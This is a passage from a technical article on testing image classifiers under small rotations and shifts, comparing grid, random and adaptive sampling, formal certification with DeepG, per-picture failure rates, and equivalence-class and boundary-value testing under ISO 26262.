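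In these plots, networks of the same design, tested over the same range of angles, showed different amounts of fragmentation depending on how they were trained, so the scatter can't come from the grid spacing alone. However, the comparison was made by eye, without counting runs or isolated failing angles.

Shifman and Weiss's single-pixel maps and Engstrom and colleagues' loss surfaces are two-dimensional, but they don't show labels or include connectedness statistics. These plots therefore don't show how many separate failing regions a typical photograph has.

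### When the correct answers are the islands

Much larger changes can reverse the pattern. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated and moved three-dimensional computer models instead of flat pictures. They rendered 30 detailed models of vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background and classified the images with Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The network was right 83% of the time when each object was shown from 36 common viewpoints, so the rendering itself wasn't a serious obstacle.

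They then drew poses at random, turning the objects through the full circle about three axes and placing them anywhere in the camera's view up to a maximum distance. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of the samples correctly. Confident mistakes were spread almost evenly across the range of poses, while correct answers clustered around certain angles and at short distances. Some of the failures involved distant objects, which fill little of the picture, so they are less surprising than a failure on an upside-down bus at close range.

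One of their maps varies pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways) for 15 four-wheeled vehicles, with the other four parameters fixed. Correct answers form small, "highly localized" areas, and the network misclassified all 15 vehicles at 83% of the sampled poses. A coarse grid is enough to find failures here, but finding every pose at which the network works would be difficult.

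Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far a correctly classified object could move before the network failed. For each object they chose 100 poses with correct answers, changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that caused a mistake. These are the medians:

| Parameter | Smallest change that caused a mistake | Share of random changes that failed |
|---|---|---|
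| Yaw (turning left or right) | 10.31° | 69% |
| Pitch | 8.02° | 83% |
| Roll | 9.17° | 81% |
| Horizontal position | 2 pixels | 42% |
| Vertical position | 4.5 pixels | 49% |
| Distance | 5.4% change in apparent size | 81% |

The true smallest changes may be smaller than those found. One hundred random values over a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so they would hit a failing band 0.1 degrees wide only about 3% of the time. The 8.02-degree figure is therefore an upper limit that depends on sampling density, as it would with a grid.

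### Certifying a whole interval of angles

Certification tries to prove that the classifier is right at every angle in an interval, including the angles between grid points. DeepG, a tool built by Balunović and colleagues, does this for pieces of the parameter range, here called cells, such as the angles from 4 to 5 degrees. A cell can also span several parameters, such as an angle and two shifts.

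For each pixel, DeepG looks for one straight line that stays below the pixel's value throughout the cell and another that stays above it. Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of a handwritten digit, as the angle φ runs from 0 to 45 degrees (0.785 radians). Black is 0 and white is 1. DeepG starts by sampling five angles:

| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
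| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The best line on or below these five values is 1.07 − 0.90φ, but it rises above the pixel's true value at some angles that DeepG didn't sample. At φ = 0, for example, it gives 1.07, although no pixel can be brighter than 1.

DeepG therefore calculates how far the line could rise above the true curve anywhere in the cell. It uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a function can change, to bound this excess between tested points. Where the bound is still too loose, it divides the interval further. In the example, the calculated maximum excess is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the whole line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The lowered line is below the pixel's value at every angle in the cell, including those DeepG did not sample.

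A second program, the verifier, passes the limits for all the pixels through the network layer by layer to compute a lower and an upper limit for each label's score. If, for example, the score for "dog" stays between 4.1 and 5.0 in a cell and every other score stays below 3.6, the classifier labels the picture "dog" throughout the cell. The cell is then an equivalence class for that picture.

If the limit for "cat" were 4.3 instead, the cell would be undecided. The true scores might still never overlap, because the limits on pixels and scores also allow combinations that no rotation can produce. Dividing the cell usually helps, since a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter interval. But a cell that contains a failing angle can never be certified, and testing individual angles in it may reveal the failure.

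### What certificates have covered

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reran DeepG alongside their own version, Super-DeepG. Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table shows results for the first 100 test pictures in each dataset, using networks from the DeepG experiments.

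| | Range | Cell size | Correct when unchanged | Certified | Time per picture, DeepG | Time per picture, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | −30° to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| MNIST, rotation | −30° to 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | −10° to 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| MNIST, shifts | −1 to 1 pixel each way | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 461 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

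Part of the speed difference comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on ordinary processors. The certified shares are the same for both tools.

In the first row, all 98 digits that the network labelled correctly kept their labels at every angle within 30 degrees. These pictures therefore have no band of failing angles, however narrow, in that range, which no grid could have established. The same is true of the 65 certified CIFAR-10 pictures within 10 degrees. The other nine correctly labelled pictures may contain failing angles, or the limits may have been too loose to certify them.

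The two MNIST rotation results use the same network, pictures and range, but enlarging the cells from 1 to 6 degrees loosened the limits and reduced the certified share from 98% to 86%. All 12 digits that lost their certificates are known to be safe, because they were certified with the smaller cells. The certified share is thus only a lower limit on the share of pictures that never fail.

Larger pictures require much smaller cells. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a network with no special training for rotations on 18% of pictures, for rotations within 5 degrees, using cells a few hundredths of a degree wide. The older FGV method, which uses looser bounds, certified 10% with cells of 0.0002 degrees and ran out of memory with cells half that size.

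FGV's results on CIFAR-10 also illustrate how loose limits reduce the share of pictures that can be certified. With the network in the table above, it certified 6% of pictures at a cell size of 0.002 degrees and 23% at 0.00002 degrees. Making the cells another ten times smaller, which required ten million per picture, brought no improvement. In exact arithmetic the share should keep rising as the cells shrink, so rounding errors may have prevented further gains.

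Each row of the table covers either rotation or shifts, but the failures on the 775-point grids often required both. DeepG can handle combinations, but the cell counts for each parameter are multiplied together. The full MNIST range of 30 degrees and 3 pixels each way, divided into cells of 1 degree by 0.2 pixels by 0.2 pixels, contains 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 cells. At the speed measured for shifts, Super-DeepG would need about 12 minutes per digit, or 84 days for 10,000 digits. It would probably take longer, because limits that cover three parameters at once are looser.

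In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of certification from flat rotations to camera movements. Turning a camera sideways changes the perspective as well as the position of objects. They certified 76% of 100 MNIST digits for camera turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for turns of up to 5 degrees and none for turns of up to 10. They note that the usual remedy for failed certification is to divide the range into smaller intervals, so the last result doesn't mean that every digit has an angle at which the classifier fails.

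The fill rule also affected the certificates. For camera rotations of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the certified share was 34% with black borders and 42% when the software reflected the image at its border.

A more practical test used a network that decides whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. The network had not been trained to be robust. Certification succeeded for 16% of pictures with camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% with rotations of up to 1 degree. Most pictures remain undecided, so these results don't show that the network fails on 99% of pictures after a 1-degree rotation.

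### Why a rate limit for the whole network makes the grid too fine

With a Lipschitz bound, an ordinary grid could in principle prove that the label stays the same between tested angles. If the margin is m at a tested angle and can't change by more than L per degree, the label can't change within m/L degrees on either side. With a margin of 3 at each tested angle and a limit of 6 per degree, the label holds for half a degree on each side, so tests slightly less than 1 degree apart would cover every angle between them.

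For single pixels, such limits are reasonably tight. A pixel 14 pixels from the centre moves about 0.24 pixels per degree of rotation. Under bilinear interpolation, its value can change by at most about 0.35 per degree, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a cell 1 degree wide, the value stays within about 0.17 of what it is at the cell's midpoint.

It is much harder to put a tight bound on how fast a network's output changes, because changes in one layer can cancel in the next. If two units in one layer each rise by 3 per degree of rotation and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference stays constant. A bound based only on each unit's maximum rate must allow for one rising while the other falls, which gives 6 per degree.

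The usual shortcut multiplies the limits of all the layers, so the slack multiplies as well. In an invented network, ten layers can each enlarge a change at most threefold, which allows an enlargement of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Suppose the true maximum for the whole network is 20, one degree of rotation changes the picture by 2 units, and the smallest margin at any tested angle is 5:

| | Safe distance on each side | Tests needed for 60 degrees |
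|---|---|---|
| Product of the layer limits | 0.00004° | About 709,000 |
| True maximum | 0.125° | 240 |

Even the true maximum slope may be wasteful, because a uniform grid has to use it everywhere, together with the smallest margin. Certification avoids part of this waste by calculating new limits for each cell.

Durand and colleagues mention two tools that apply Lipschitz methods to the network itself, DeepGO and Wang and colleagues' GeoRobust. DeepG and its successors use Lipschitz bounds only for the pixel values and use the verifier for the network. The pixel calculation is short, so the bounds can't loosen much.

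## Random sampling: how many tests it takes to hit scattered failures

A grid's chance of finding a failure depends on the arrangement of the failing angles and shifts. With independent random draws, only their total share matters. If a classifier mislabels a picture under a share p of the allowed transformations, one random draw passes with probability 1 − p, and n draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

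1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On either of the two strips in the first section, for example, five random draws find a failure with probability 86%.

| Failure rate | Average number of draws to the first failure | Draws for a 50% chance of a failure | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

A tester can also use the last column to bound the failure rate when every test passes. If the failure rate were 1% or more, 299 tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees 299 passes and no failures can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The classifier may still fail sometimes. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 299 tests would all pass 22% of the time.

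The claim holds only for the distribution the tester drew from. Rotations drawn uniformly within 30 degrees are poor evidence about a camera that rarely tilts by more than 3 degrees. Chen and colleagues note in their 2009 synthesis of the testing literature that testers who want to estimate reliability may sample according to the program's expected use, known as its operational profile.

Random shifts also avoid the problem of a grid step that matches a network's subsampling factor.

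### Tests that keep their distance

Scattered failures weaken adaptive random testing, which relies on failures being close together. For each new test, the version Chen and colleagues described in 2004 draws ten random candidates, measures each one's distance to the nearest earlier test, and runs the farthest one. Suppose a tester has tried −20 and 5 degrees, and three of the candidates are −12, 8 and 22 degrees. Their nearest earlier tests are 8, 3 and 17 degrees away, so the method would choose 22 degrees from these three.

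The 2004 experiment used 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors and failure rates between 0.03% and 0.18%. The researchers ran both methods 3,000 times on each program and counted the tests up to the first failure. The adaptive method needed 34% to 52% fewer tests on nine programs. On the program with the largest gain, the average fell from 1,431 tests to 686. The gains on the other three were 11%, 1.7% and 1.2%, and the last two were within the margin of error.

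The 2004 paper doesn't give each program's failure pattern, so it can't show directly that shape caused the difference. But the 2004 experiment was a rerun of an earlier one, so the trial in the first section, which found no significant advantage on point patterns, may well have used the same 12 programs.

The two strips show why the gain disappears. On strip A, where the failures form one run, only 5% of the points next to a correct point fail, compared with 32% of all points, so avoiding points near a passed test saves effort. On strip B, 35% of the points next to a correct point fail, so a passed test gives no reason to look elsewhere.

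Adaptive random testing also needs a single measure of distance between tests that differ in both angle and shift. A rotation of 1 degree moves the edge of a 32-pixel picture by about 0.28 pixels, so a tester might treat 1 degree as equal to a shift of 0.28 pixels. If the distance measure is poorly chosen, the method can be little better than plain random testing, even though it requires more computation.

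### The most that spacing can gain

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, worked out how much any such method could gain. They assumed a tester who knows the failure region's size, shape and orientation but not its location. The 2009 synthesis by Chen and colleagues outlines the argument that the best strategy is to space the tests regularly, just close enough together to catch the region, and run them in any order.

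Suppose one failing band takes up 3 of 60 degrees. Twenty tests placed 3 degrees apart include exactly one failure, which turns up after 10.5 tests on average. Random testing at the same failure rate of 5% needs 20 on average. Knowing the failure pattern can therefore at most halve the average number of tests, even when there are several contiguous regions. Adaptive random testing usually needs 30% to 50% fewer tests than random testing and uses less information, so it is close to this limit.

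The limit applies to the average number of tests. Spacing can help more when the tester wants a high chance of finding a failure with a fixed number of tests, but only if the failures are contiguous. In the next table, failing angles make up 0.6 degrees of a 60-degree range:

| Failing angles | 100 evenly spaced tests find a failure | 100 random tests find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One band of 0.6 degrees | 100% | 63% |
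| Ten bands of 0.06 degrees at random positions | 65% | 63% |

Breaking the band into ten pieces removes nearly all the advantage of even spacing, while the random tests do just as well as before.

A tester can beat the limit by using information about where failures are likely to be. Extreme rotations and shifts are an obvious place to look. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) tested a similar idea with random changes to pixel values. Around each of 1,000 correctly classified pictures, they sampled either changes of any size up to a maximum or only changes of exactly the maximum size. In two hours of testing on CIFAR-10, they found 1,561 failures by sampling all sizes and 1,655 by sampling only the maximum.

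The difference is small because an MNIST picture has 784 pixel values, and in 784 dimensions about 86% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.25% of its radius. The two methods therefore test nearly the same pictures. With three parameters, only 0.75% of the volume lies that close to the surface, so testing only the most extreme rotations and shifts would be very different from sampling the whole range. It might find failures faster, but it would miss any picture that fails only at moderate angles.

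### Some pictures fail far more than others

An average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across pictures. Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network classified 60.93% of pictures correctly after one random rotation and shift. If every picture had the same failure rate, the network would classify about 0.7% of them (0.6093¹⁰) correctly on all ten random draws. The measured share in the worst-of-10 test was 20.13%.

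| Accuracy | One random draw | Ten draws, same rate for all pictures | Ten draws, same rate for all originally correct pictures | Worst-of-10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.23% | 55% | 59% | 73.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.93% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 20.13% |
| ImageNet | 63.39% | 1.0% | 12% | 47.83% |

The fourth column is calculated by assuming that pictures the network mislabels even without a transformation fail on every draw, and that all the others fail at the same rate. The measured accuracy is still far higher than the values in this column, so the mislabeled pictures don't explain the whole difference, and the originally correct pictures must also differ widely in how often they fail.

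In general, for the same accuracy after one draw, more pictures survive repeated testing when their failure rates are more unequal. For example, accuracy after one draw is 50% if half the pictures always fail and the rest never do, or if every picture fails half the time. After ten draws, it is still 50% in the first case but only 0.1% in the second.

Failures can be concentrated in some pictures and still be scattered within each one. A photograph that fails at 40% of the angles would give the same worst-of-10 result whether its failures fell in one run of neighboring angles or in ten.

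After training with random rotations and shifts, the remaining failures are also concentrated in certain pictures. The augmented CIFAR-10 network classified 90.92% of pictures correctly on one random draw. If every picture had the same failure rate, 39% would be classified correctly on all ten of ten draws, but the measured figure was 79.92%.

Because of this concentration, repeated tests on one picture give partly redundant information. Suppose the pictures' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, chosen to match both CIFAR-10 figures for the standard network. The results of two tests on the same picture then have a correlation of about 0.39. A thousand tests, ten on each of 100 pictures, would estimate the overall failure rate about as precisely as 220 tests on 220 different pictures.

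But one test per picture isn't enough to find the vulnerable pictures, and even ten may be too few. On MNIST, 73.32% of digits passed ten random draws, while only 26.02% passed the full grid of 775 points. So at least 47% of the digits passed the ten draws but failed somewhere on the grid. Their failure rates are probably low, since a digit that fails 1% of the time has a 90% chance of passing ten draws.

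### Measuring the failure rate of each picture

In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) estimated a failure rate for each picture. They rotated each picture by a random angle within 30 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels along each axis, the same range that Engstrom and colleagues used for small pictures. They call the transformed versions the picture's neighbours, and drew 50 for each picture in most experiments.

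Their measure is neighbour accuracy, the share of these versions, including the original picture, that the network labels correctly. If a picture has five neighbours and the network is right on four of them and on the original, its neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83.3%. They call a picture robust if its neighbour accuracy is above a cutoff and weak if it is below, and they used cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.50.

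The experiment used three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Three convolutional networks, a VGG, a ResNet and a wide ResNet, were trained on each dataset, making nine in all. The CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 89% to 91% of unchanged pictures and 69% to 76% of transformed ones.

On CIFAR-10, averaged over the three networks, 42% of the 10,000 test pictures had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% were below 0.50. The paper's detection results imply that about 51% of the pictures were below 0.75 for the ResNet and about 36% for the VGG. Most of the other pictures had very high neighbour accuracy, which agrees with the concentration in the worst-of-10 figures.

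Fifty neighbours per picture are enough to describe a dataset, but they give only a rough estimate of a single picture's neighbour accuracy. If the true accuracy is 0.75, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so many pictures near the cutoff could fall on the wrong side of it. Even if all 50 neighbours are classified correctly, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

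Zhong and colleagues also compared networks trained on the same data. Between any two, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 for 60% of the pictures on CIFAR-10, 76% on Fashion-MNIST and 81% on SVHN. This suggests that a picture that is weak for one network is a good candidate for testing on a similar one. The researchers conclude that robustness seems to be an intrinsic property of the picture, which goes somewhat too far. Many pictures almost never fail, so the networks agree on them automatically. On CIFAR-10, accuracy still differed by 0.2 or more for 40% of the pictures, and all three networks were convolutional.

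### Finding weak pictures with 15 queries

Neighbour accuracy requires the correct label, which a system in use doesn't have. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of weakness that depends only on the network's outputs. They noticed that the neighbours of weak pictures tend to receive several different labels. In their opening example, a network labels a picture of a bird correctly but labels three rotated versions as an airplane, a cat and a dog.

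They measure this with the Simpson index,

λ = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

where pᵢ is the share of the versions that receive label i. This is the probability that two versions, drawn at random with replacement, have the same label. If all versions receive one label, λ is 1. If three of five are labelled A and two B, λ is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With two As, two Bs and one C, it falls to 0.36. The paper calls λ the diversity score, although a high value means low diversity.

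To check a new picture, their tool draws 15 random neighbours, labels them, and flags the picture as weak if λ is below a threshold set in advance on labelled data. They chose 15 because the correlation between λ and neighbour accuracy had passed 0.8 on every dataset at that number and rose only slowly with more neighbours. On CIFAR-10, the 15 queries took about half a millisecond.

They judged the tool by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are weak) with recall (the share of weak pictures that the tool flags). The last two columns, for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, follow from the counts in the paper.

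| Cutoff for a weak picture | Average F1, nine combinations | Precision, CIFAR-10 ResNet | Recall, CIFAR-10 ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy below 0.75 | 96.5% | 95% | 93% |
| Neighbour accuracy below 0.50 | 72.9% | 64% | 60% |

At the stricter cutoff, about a third of the ResNet's flagged pictures were false alarms, and the tool missed 40% of the weak ones. A likely reason is that λ doesn't depend on which labels are correct. Suppose a network labels one picture of a cat "cat" in 60% of its versions and "dog" in 40%, and labels another picture of a cat "cat" in 40% and "dog" in 60%. Both have a λ of 0.52. With a cutoff of 0.75 both are weak, so giving them the same λ causes no error. With a cutoff of 0.50 only the second is weak, and the tool can't separate them. A picture of a cat that the network labels "dog" in every version has a λ of 1 and looks perfectly robust.

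The network's confidence in the original picture, which takes a single query to measure, was a much worse guide to which pictures were weak than fifteen random queries. Flagging pictures with low confidence gave F1 scores between 10% and 44% at the 0.75 cutoff. Most of the flagged pictures were weak, but this method missed the many pictures that the network labels correctly and confidently and then gets wrong after a small rotation.

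The looser cutoff for "robust" is lenient. A picture with a neighbour accuracy of 0.76 meets it, although the network mislabels nearly a quarter of the picture's rotated and translated versions. Such a picture would pass a worst-of-10 test only about 6% of the time.

Neither score shows where the failures are. Strips A and B would have the same neighbour accuracy, and the same λ if their wrong labels were the same. A tester could record the angle and shifts of each draw and check whether nearby draws tend to fail together, but 50 draws are sparse across three parameters. The nearest other draw is typically about 15% of the range away, equivalent to 9 degrees of rotation or 0.9 pixels of shift. Draws this far apart may reveal large failing regions, but not the alternation between neighbouring 2-degree steps.

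### A 2% failure rate over 30 views

A low failure rate can still cause frequent failures in repeated use. If a classifier fails on 2% of views, the chance of at least one failure in 30 independent views is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

Real views are rarely independent. The worst-of-10 figures already show how misleading the assumption can be. On ImageNet it predicts that 99% of pictures will fail at least once in ten draws, but only 52% did. A video adds a further complication, because the angle changes little from one frame to the next. The following invented cases all have an overall failure rate of 2%:

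| Views and failures | Chance of at least one failure in 30 views |
|---|---|
| Independent views, all with the same failure rate | 45% |
| Random views of one object, where 4% of objects fail on half of their views and the others never fail | 4% |
| A camera turning 0.1 degrees per frame, one failing band of 1.2 degrees in a 60-degree range | 7% |
| The same camera, twelve failing bands of 0.1 degrees spaced 5 degrees apart | 60% |

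In the last two cases, the video starts at a random angle and covers about 3 degrees. It usually misses a single wide band of failures, but it will probably hit a narrow band if there is one every 5 degrees. The arrangement of failures can therefore greatly affect how likely a camera moving slowly through the range is to encounter one.

If the image rotates by 0.1 degrees per frame, a band of misclassified angles 1.2 degrees wide produces 12 wrong frames in a row, while a band 0.1 degrees wide produces one. Taking the most common label over several frames would correct the single error but probably not the run of 12. Scattered failures may therefore be more frequent in a video but easier to filter out.

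To estimate the failure rate per video, a tester should draw whole videos at random rather than calculate it from the rate per frame. The formula at the start of this section then applies, with each video as one test.

### Rotations and shifts have to vary together

A tester might save effort by sampling rotations and shifts separately and multiplying the two accuracies. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as the starting point for a testing tool. If a network classifies 90% of pictures correctly after one kind of change and 80% after another, and the two act independently, it should classify 72% correctly after both. The method checks this prediction against measured results with a chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and measured values, relative to the expected sampling error.

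The averages published by Engstrom and colleagues allow a similar check. The expected accuracy below is the product of the two separate accuracies, divided by the accuracy on unchanged pictures. Dividing keeps pictures the network always gets wrong from being counted twice.

| Accuracy after one random draw | Shift only | Rotation only | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
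| MNIST | 98.61% | 95.68% | 95.0% | 94.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.54% | 75.36% | 72.0% | 60.93% |
| ImageNet | 73.24% | 67.90% | 65.5% | 63.39% |

The combination does more damage than the rule predicts on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the gap is 11 percentage points, while the sampling error on 10,000 pictures is about half a point. Separate tests would therefore have given too favourable an estimate.

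Part of the interaction comes from interpolation. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, analyse very small movements under the bilinear rule. Moving a picture by a fraction of a pixel blurs it by an amount that depends on the distance moved, not the direction. If a rotation moves a pixel 0.3 to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 to the left, the pixel doesn't move overall and doesn't blur. Adding the separate effects would wrongly count both blurs, since |0.3| + |−0.3| is 0.6 while |0.3 − 0.3| is 0.

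They tested how much this matters for labels on 256 photographs, using ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, and 16,384 combined transformations on a scale of 0.4 pixels. Predictions of whether the label would change were wrong 11.97% of the time when they added up the separate effects, and 10.23% when they accounted for the interaction. Most of the errors remained, so at this scale interaction in the interpolation explains only a small part of why label changes are hard to predict. The larger movements on the CIFAR-10 grid may involve other causes.

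### Predicting combinations instead of running them

When independence fails, Arif and colleagues use a model to predict some of the results. Their tool lets the tester choose several kinds of change, each with levels from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). Three kinds make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The tool runs the 91 that involve at most two kinds of change and trains a random forest, a statistical model built from many decision trees, to predict the accuracy for the other 125.

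They tried it on four vision tasks and one language task, with changes such as blur, brightness, scaling and, for road images, shifts of 20 to 100 pixels. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, though this count includes the combinations used for training. Testing the simple combinations first gave better predictions than testing the same number of combinations chosen at random.

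This success is compatible with scattered failures because the tool predicts accuracy averaged over a whole dataset. That average can fall steadily as a change becomes more severe, even if each picture's label flips back and forth. Predicting accuracy at fixed levels therefore helps estimate an overall rate, but it can't identify which angle will cause a given picture to fail.

The tool also saves effort by testing pictures in batches of 100 and stopping once the accuracy settles. This is reasonable for common failures, but when failures are rare, the accuracy looks settled after a few batches without an error. Even 300 passes without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 passes.

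## Equivalence classes and boundary values: what one test per class can show

Random testing needs about 300 passing tests to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Equivalence classes are meant to give similar assurance with far fewer tests, if the members of each class behave alike. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) introduced the term "revealing" for a class whose members all pass or all fail, in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. Chen and colleagues also call such a class homogeneous in their 2001 survey of class-based testing.

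Such classes are uncommon even in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues cite a 1991 remark by Weyuker and Jeng that it is extremely unusual for every class to be truly homogeneous. Suppose a program doubles a number when it should square it. All numbers go through the same instructions, so a tester has good reason to put them in one class. But the program is right only for 0 and 2, and a tester who picks either will miss the fault.

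### A class of angles from 0 to 5 degrees

Suppose a requirement says that a classifier must cope with rotations from 0 to 5 degrees, and a tester treats this range as one class. These are invented results for one picture, with a dot for a correct label and an X for a wrong one:

```
Angle       0  0.5    1  1.5    2  2.5    3  3.5    4  4.5    5
Result      .    .    X    X    .    .    .    X    .    .    .
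```

The test at the middle of the class, 2.5 degrees, passes. Boundary value analysis adds the edges, 0 and 5 degrees, and the angles just inside them, 0.5 and 4.5 degrees. All five tests pass, although the classifier fails at three of the eleven angles. Five random draws with replacement from the same eleven angles would have found at least one failure 80% of the time.

Conversely, a tester who chose 1 degree as the representative would conclude that the classifier fails throughout the class, even though it is right at eight of the eleven angles.

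### Edges that exist in the code

Testing boundary values has worked well in ordinary software because the program's own conditions set the boundaries. White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, place test points around the boundaries between inputs that follow different paths through the program, because an error in a condition moves the boundary.

If a lift should accept loads of up to 500 kilograms but the programmer writes "less than 500" instead of "at most 500", the program is wrong at exactly one whole-number load. A tester drawing random whole-number loads between 0 and 1,000 kilograms would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting that load, but a single boundary test at 500 finds the error.

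If the programmer types 490 by mistake, the lift refuses the ten loads from 491 to 500. One random test from the class "0 to 500" has a 2% chance of finding the mistake, while the test at 500 is again certain to find it. In *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications and Programs*, Zhao, Lyu and Min also conclude that class-based testing is relatively ineffective against small boundary shifts, and they propose a procedure for selecting boundary tests.

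This works because the programmer took the number 500 from the specification, so the boundary in the code is usually in or near the right place.

### Edges that exist only in the requirement

An image classifier receives pixel values, not the angle. Its label changes where the scores of two labels are equal, which happens at different angles for different pictures and networks. The requirement specifies 5 degrees, but the classifier contains no comparison with that number, so there is no particular reason for the label to change there rather than at 1.8 degrees.

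Large rotations are still worth testing. In the VeriVis tests of a steering network, violations were much denser between 2 and 3 degrees than below 2. A network trained with rotations of up to 30 degrees may also perform worse beyond that range. These are reasons to expect difficult inputs near the extremes, but they don't justify any conclusion about the angles in between.

A tester can also search for the classifier's own edges, the angles at which its result changes between right and wrong. If the classifier is right at 2 degrees and wrong at 3.5, the tester tries 2.75, keeps the half in which the result changes, and repeats. Ten halvings locate an edge to within about 0.0015 degrees. However, the tester needs one passing and one failing angle to start, and the search finds only one edge even if the result changes several times between them. In the invented strip, all five planned tests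 pass, so the tester has no failing angle to start from.

Boundary tests also tend to vary one input at a time. *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, guidance from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, recommends this, with the other inputs kept at their normal values. For a rotation with two shifts, the two ends of each range and the values just inside them give 12 tests, plus one for the unchanged picture. These 13 tests would miss every picture that fails only when a rotation and a shift are combined. Such pictures made up at least 34.8% of the MNIST digits on the 775-point grid. The same guidance recommends combining boundary values where inputs depend on each other, as rotation and translation do. Testing every combination of each input's five values, including the normal one, takes 125 tests per picture.

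### What ISO 26262 recommends

Equivalence classes and boundary values have an official place in car safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and Part 6 covers software. Developers assign each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D for the highest risk. ISO (2018) lists methods for choosing test cases at three stages and gives a recommendation for each level, where + means recommended and ++ highly recommended:

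| Method and stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence classes, all three stages | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Boundary values, single software units | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Boundary values, integration of the units | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Boundary values, complete embedded software | + | + | ++ | ++ |

According to a footnote, testers can form classes by dividing inputs and outputs "such that a representative test value can be selected for each class". The footnote gives no condition for showing that the value is representative.

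ISO also recommends inspecting the code, analysing its control flow and measuring how many of its branches the tests execute. With handwritten code, these methods help to close the gap because they can show a reviewer whether all loads from 0 to 500 kilograms follow the same path. A reviewer can't check a network this way, because reading millions of weights doesn't show which angles it treats alike.

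The lists also include error guessing, which means choosing tests from experience of what tends to go wrong. For a classifier, these tests might include half-pixel shifts, which blur the image under bilinear interpolation, and shifts that change the image's alignment with the network's subsampling grid. Because they are based on known mechanisms, these tests may well find more errors than tests at the edges of the specified range.

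### Applying the standard to machine learning

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed how each requirement in the 2011 edition of Part 6 applies to machine learning. They judged equivalence classes and boundary values "directly applicable to ML given a partial specification".

A partial specification is a rule that every input and output must obey, even if nobody can define the whole task. No set of rules fully describes what a pedestrian looks like. But a developer can require the label to stay the same when the content of the picture moves one pixel to the right, which is one of Salay and Czarnecki's own examples. In symbols,

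F(g(I)) = F(I)

where I is any picture, g is the one-pixel shift and F is the classifier.

A rule like this provides the expected result for every shifted or rotated picture, so a tester can apply the methods directly to derive test cases and judge the outcomes. But the rule only specifies what the classifier should do, and a classifier that follows it at one angle may break it at the next. Salay and Czarnecki describe a class as a set of inputs "intended to produce similar behavior" in the implementation, but there is little reason to expect that similarity from a trained network.

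They also suggest convolutional networks for tasks where shifts must not change the label, reasoning that such networks are invariant to translation. But Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift changed the label for 5% to 14% of ordinary crops, so shifts still need to be tested whichever network is chosen.

Salay and Czarnecki add a requirement that developers show adequate coverage of the input domain, to compensate for the incomplete specification. They want the data to represent high-risk inputs more heavily, so that the error rate is lower where mistakes are most dangerous. The classes then serve as a plan for collecting and testing data, and this use doesn't require homogeneity.

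ISO has since published documents specifically on artificial intelligence. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, a field that includes certification.

### Why proportional sampling is never worse than random testing

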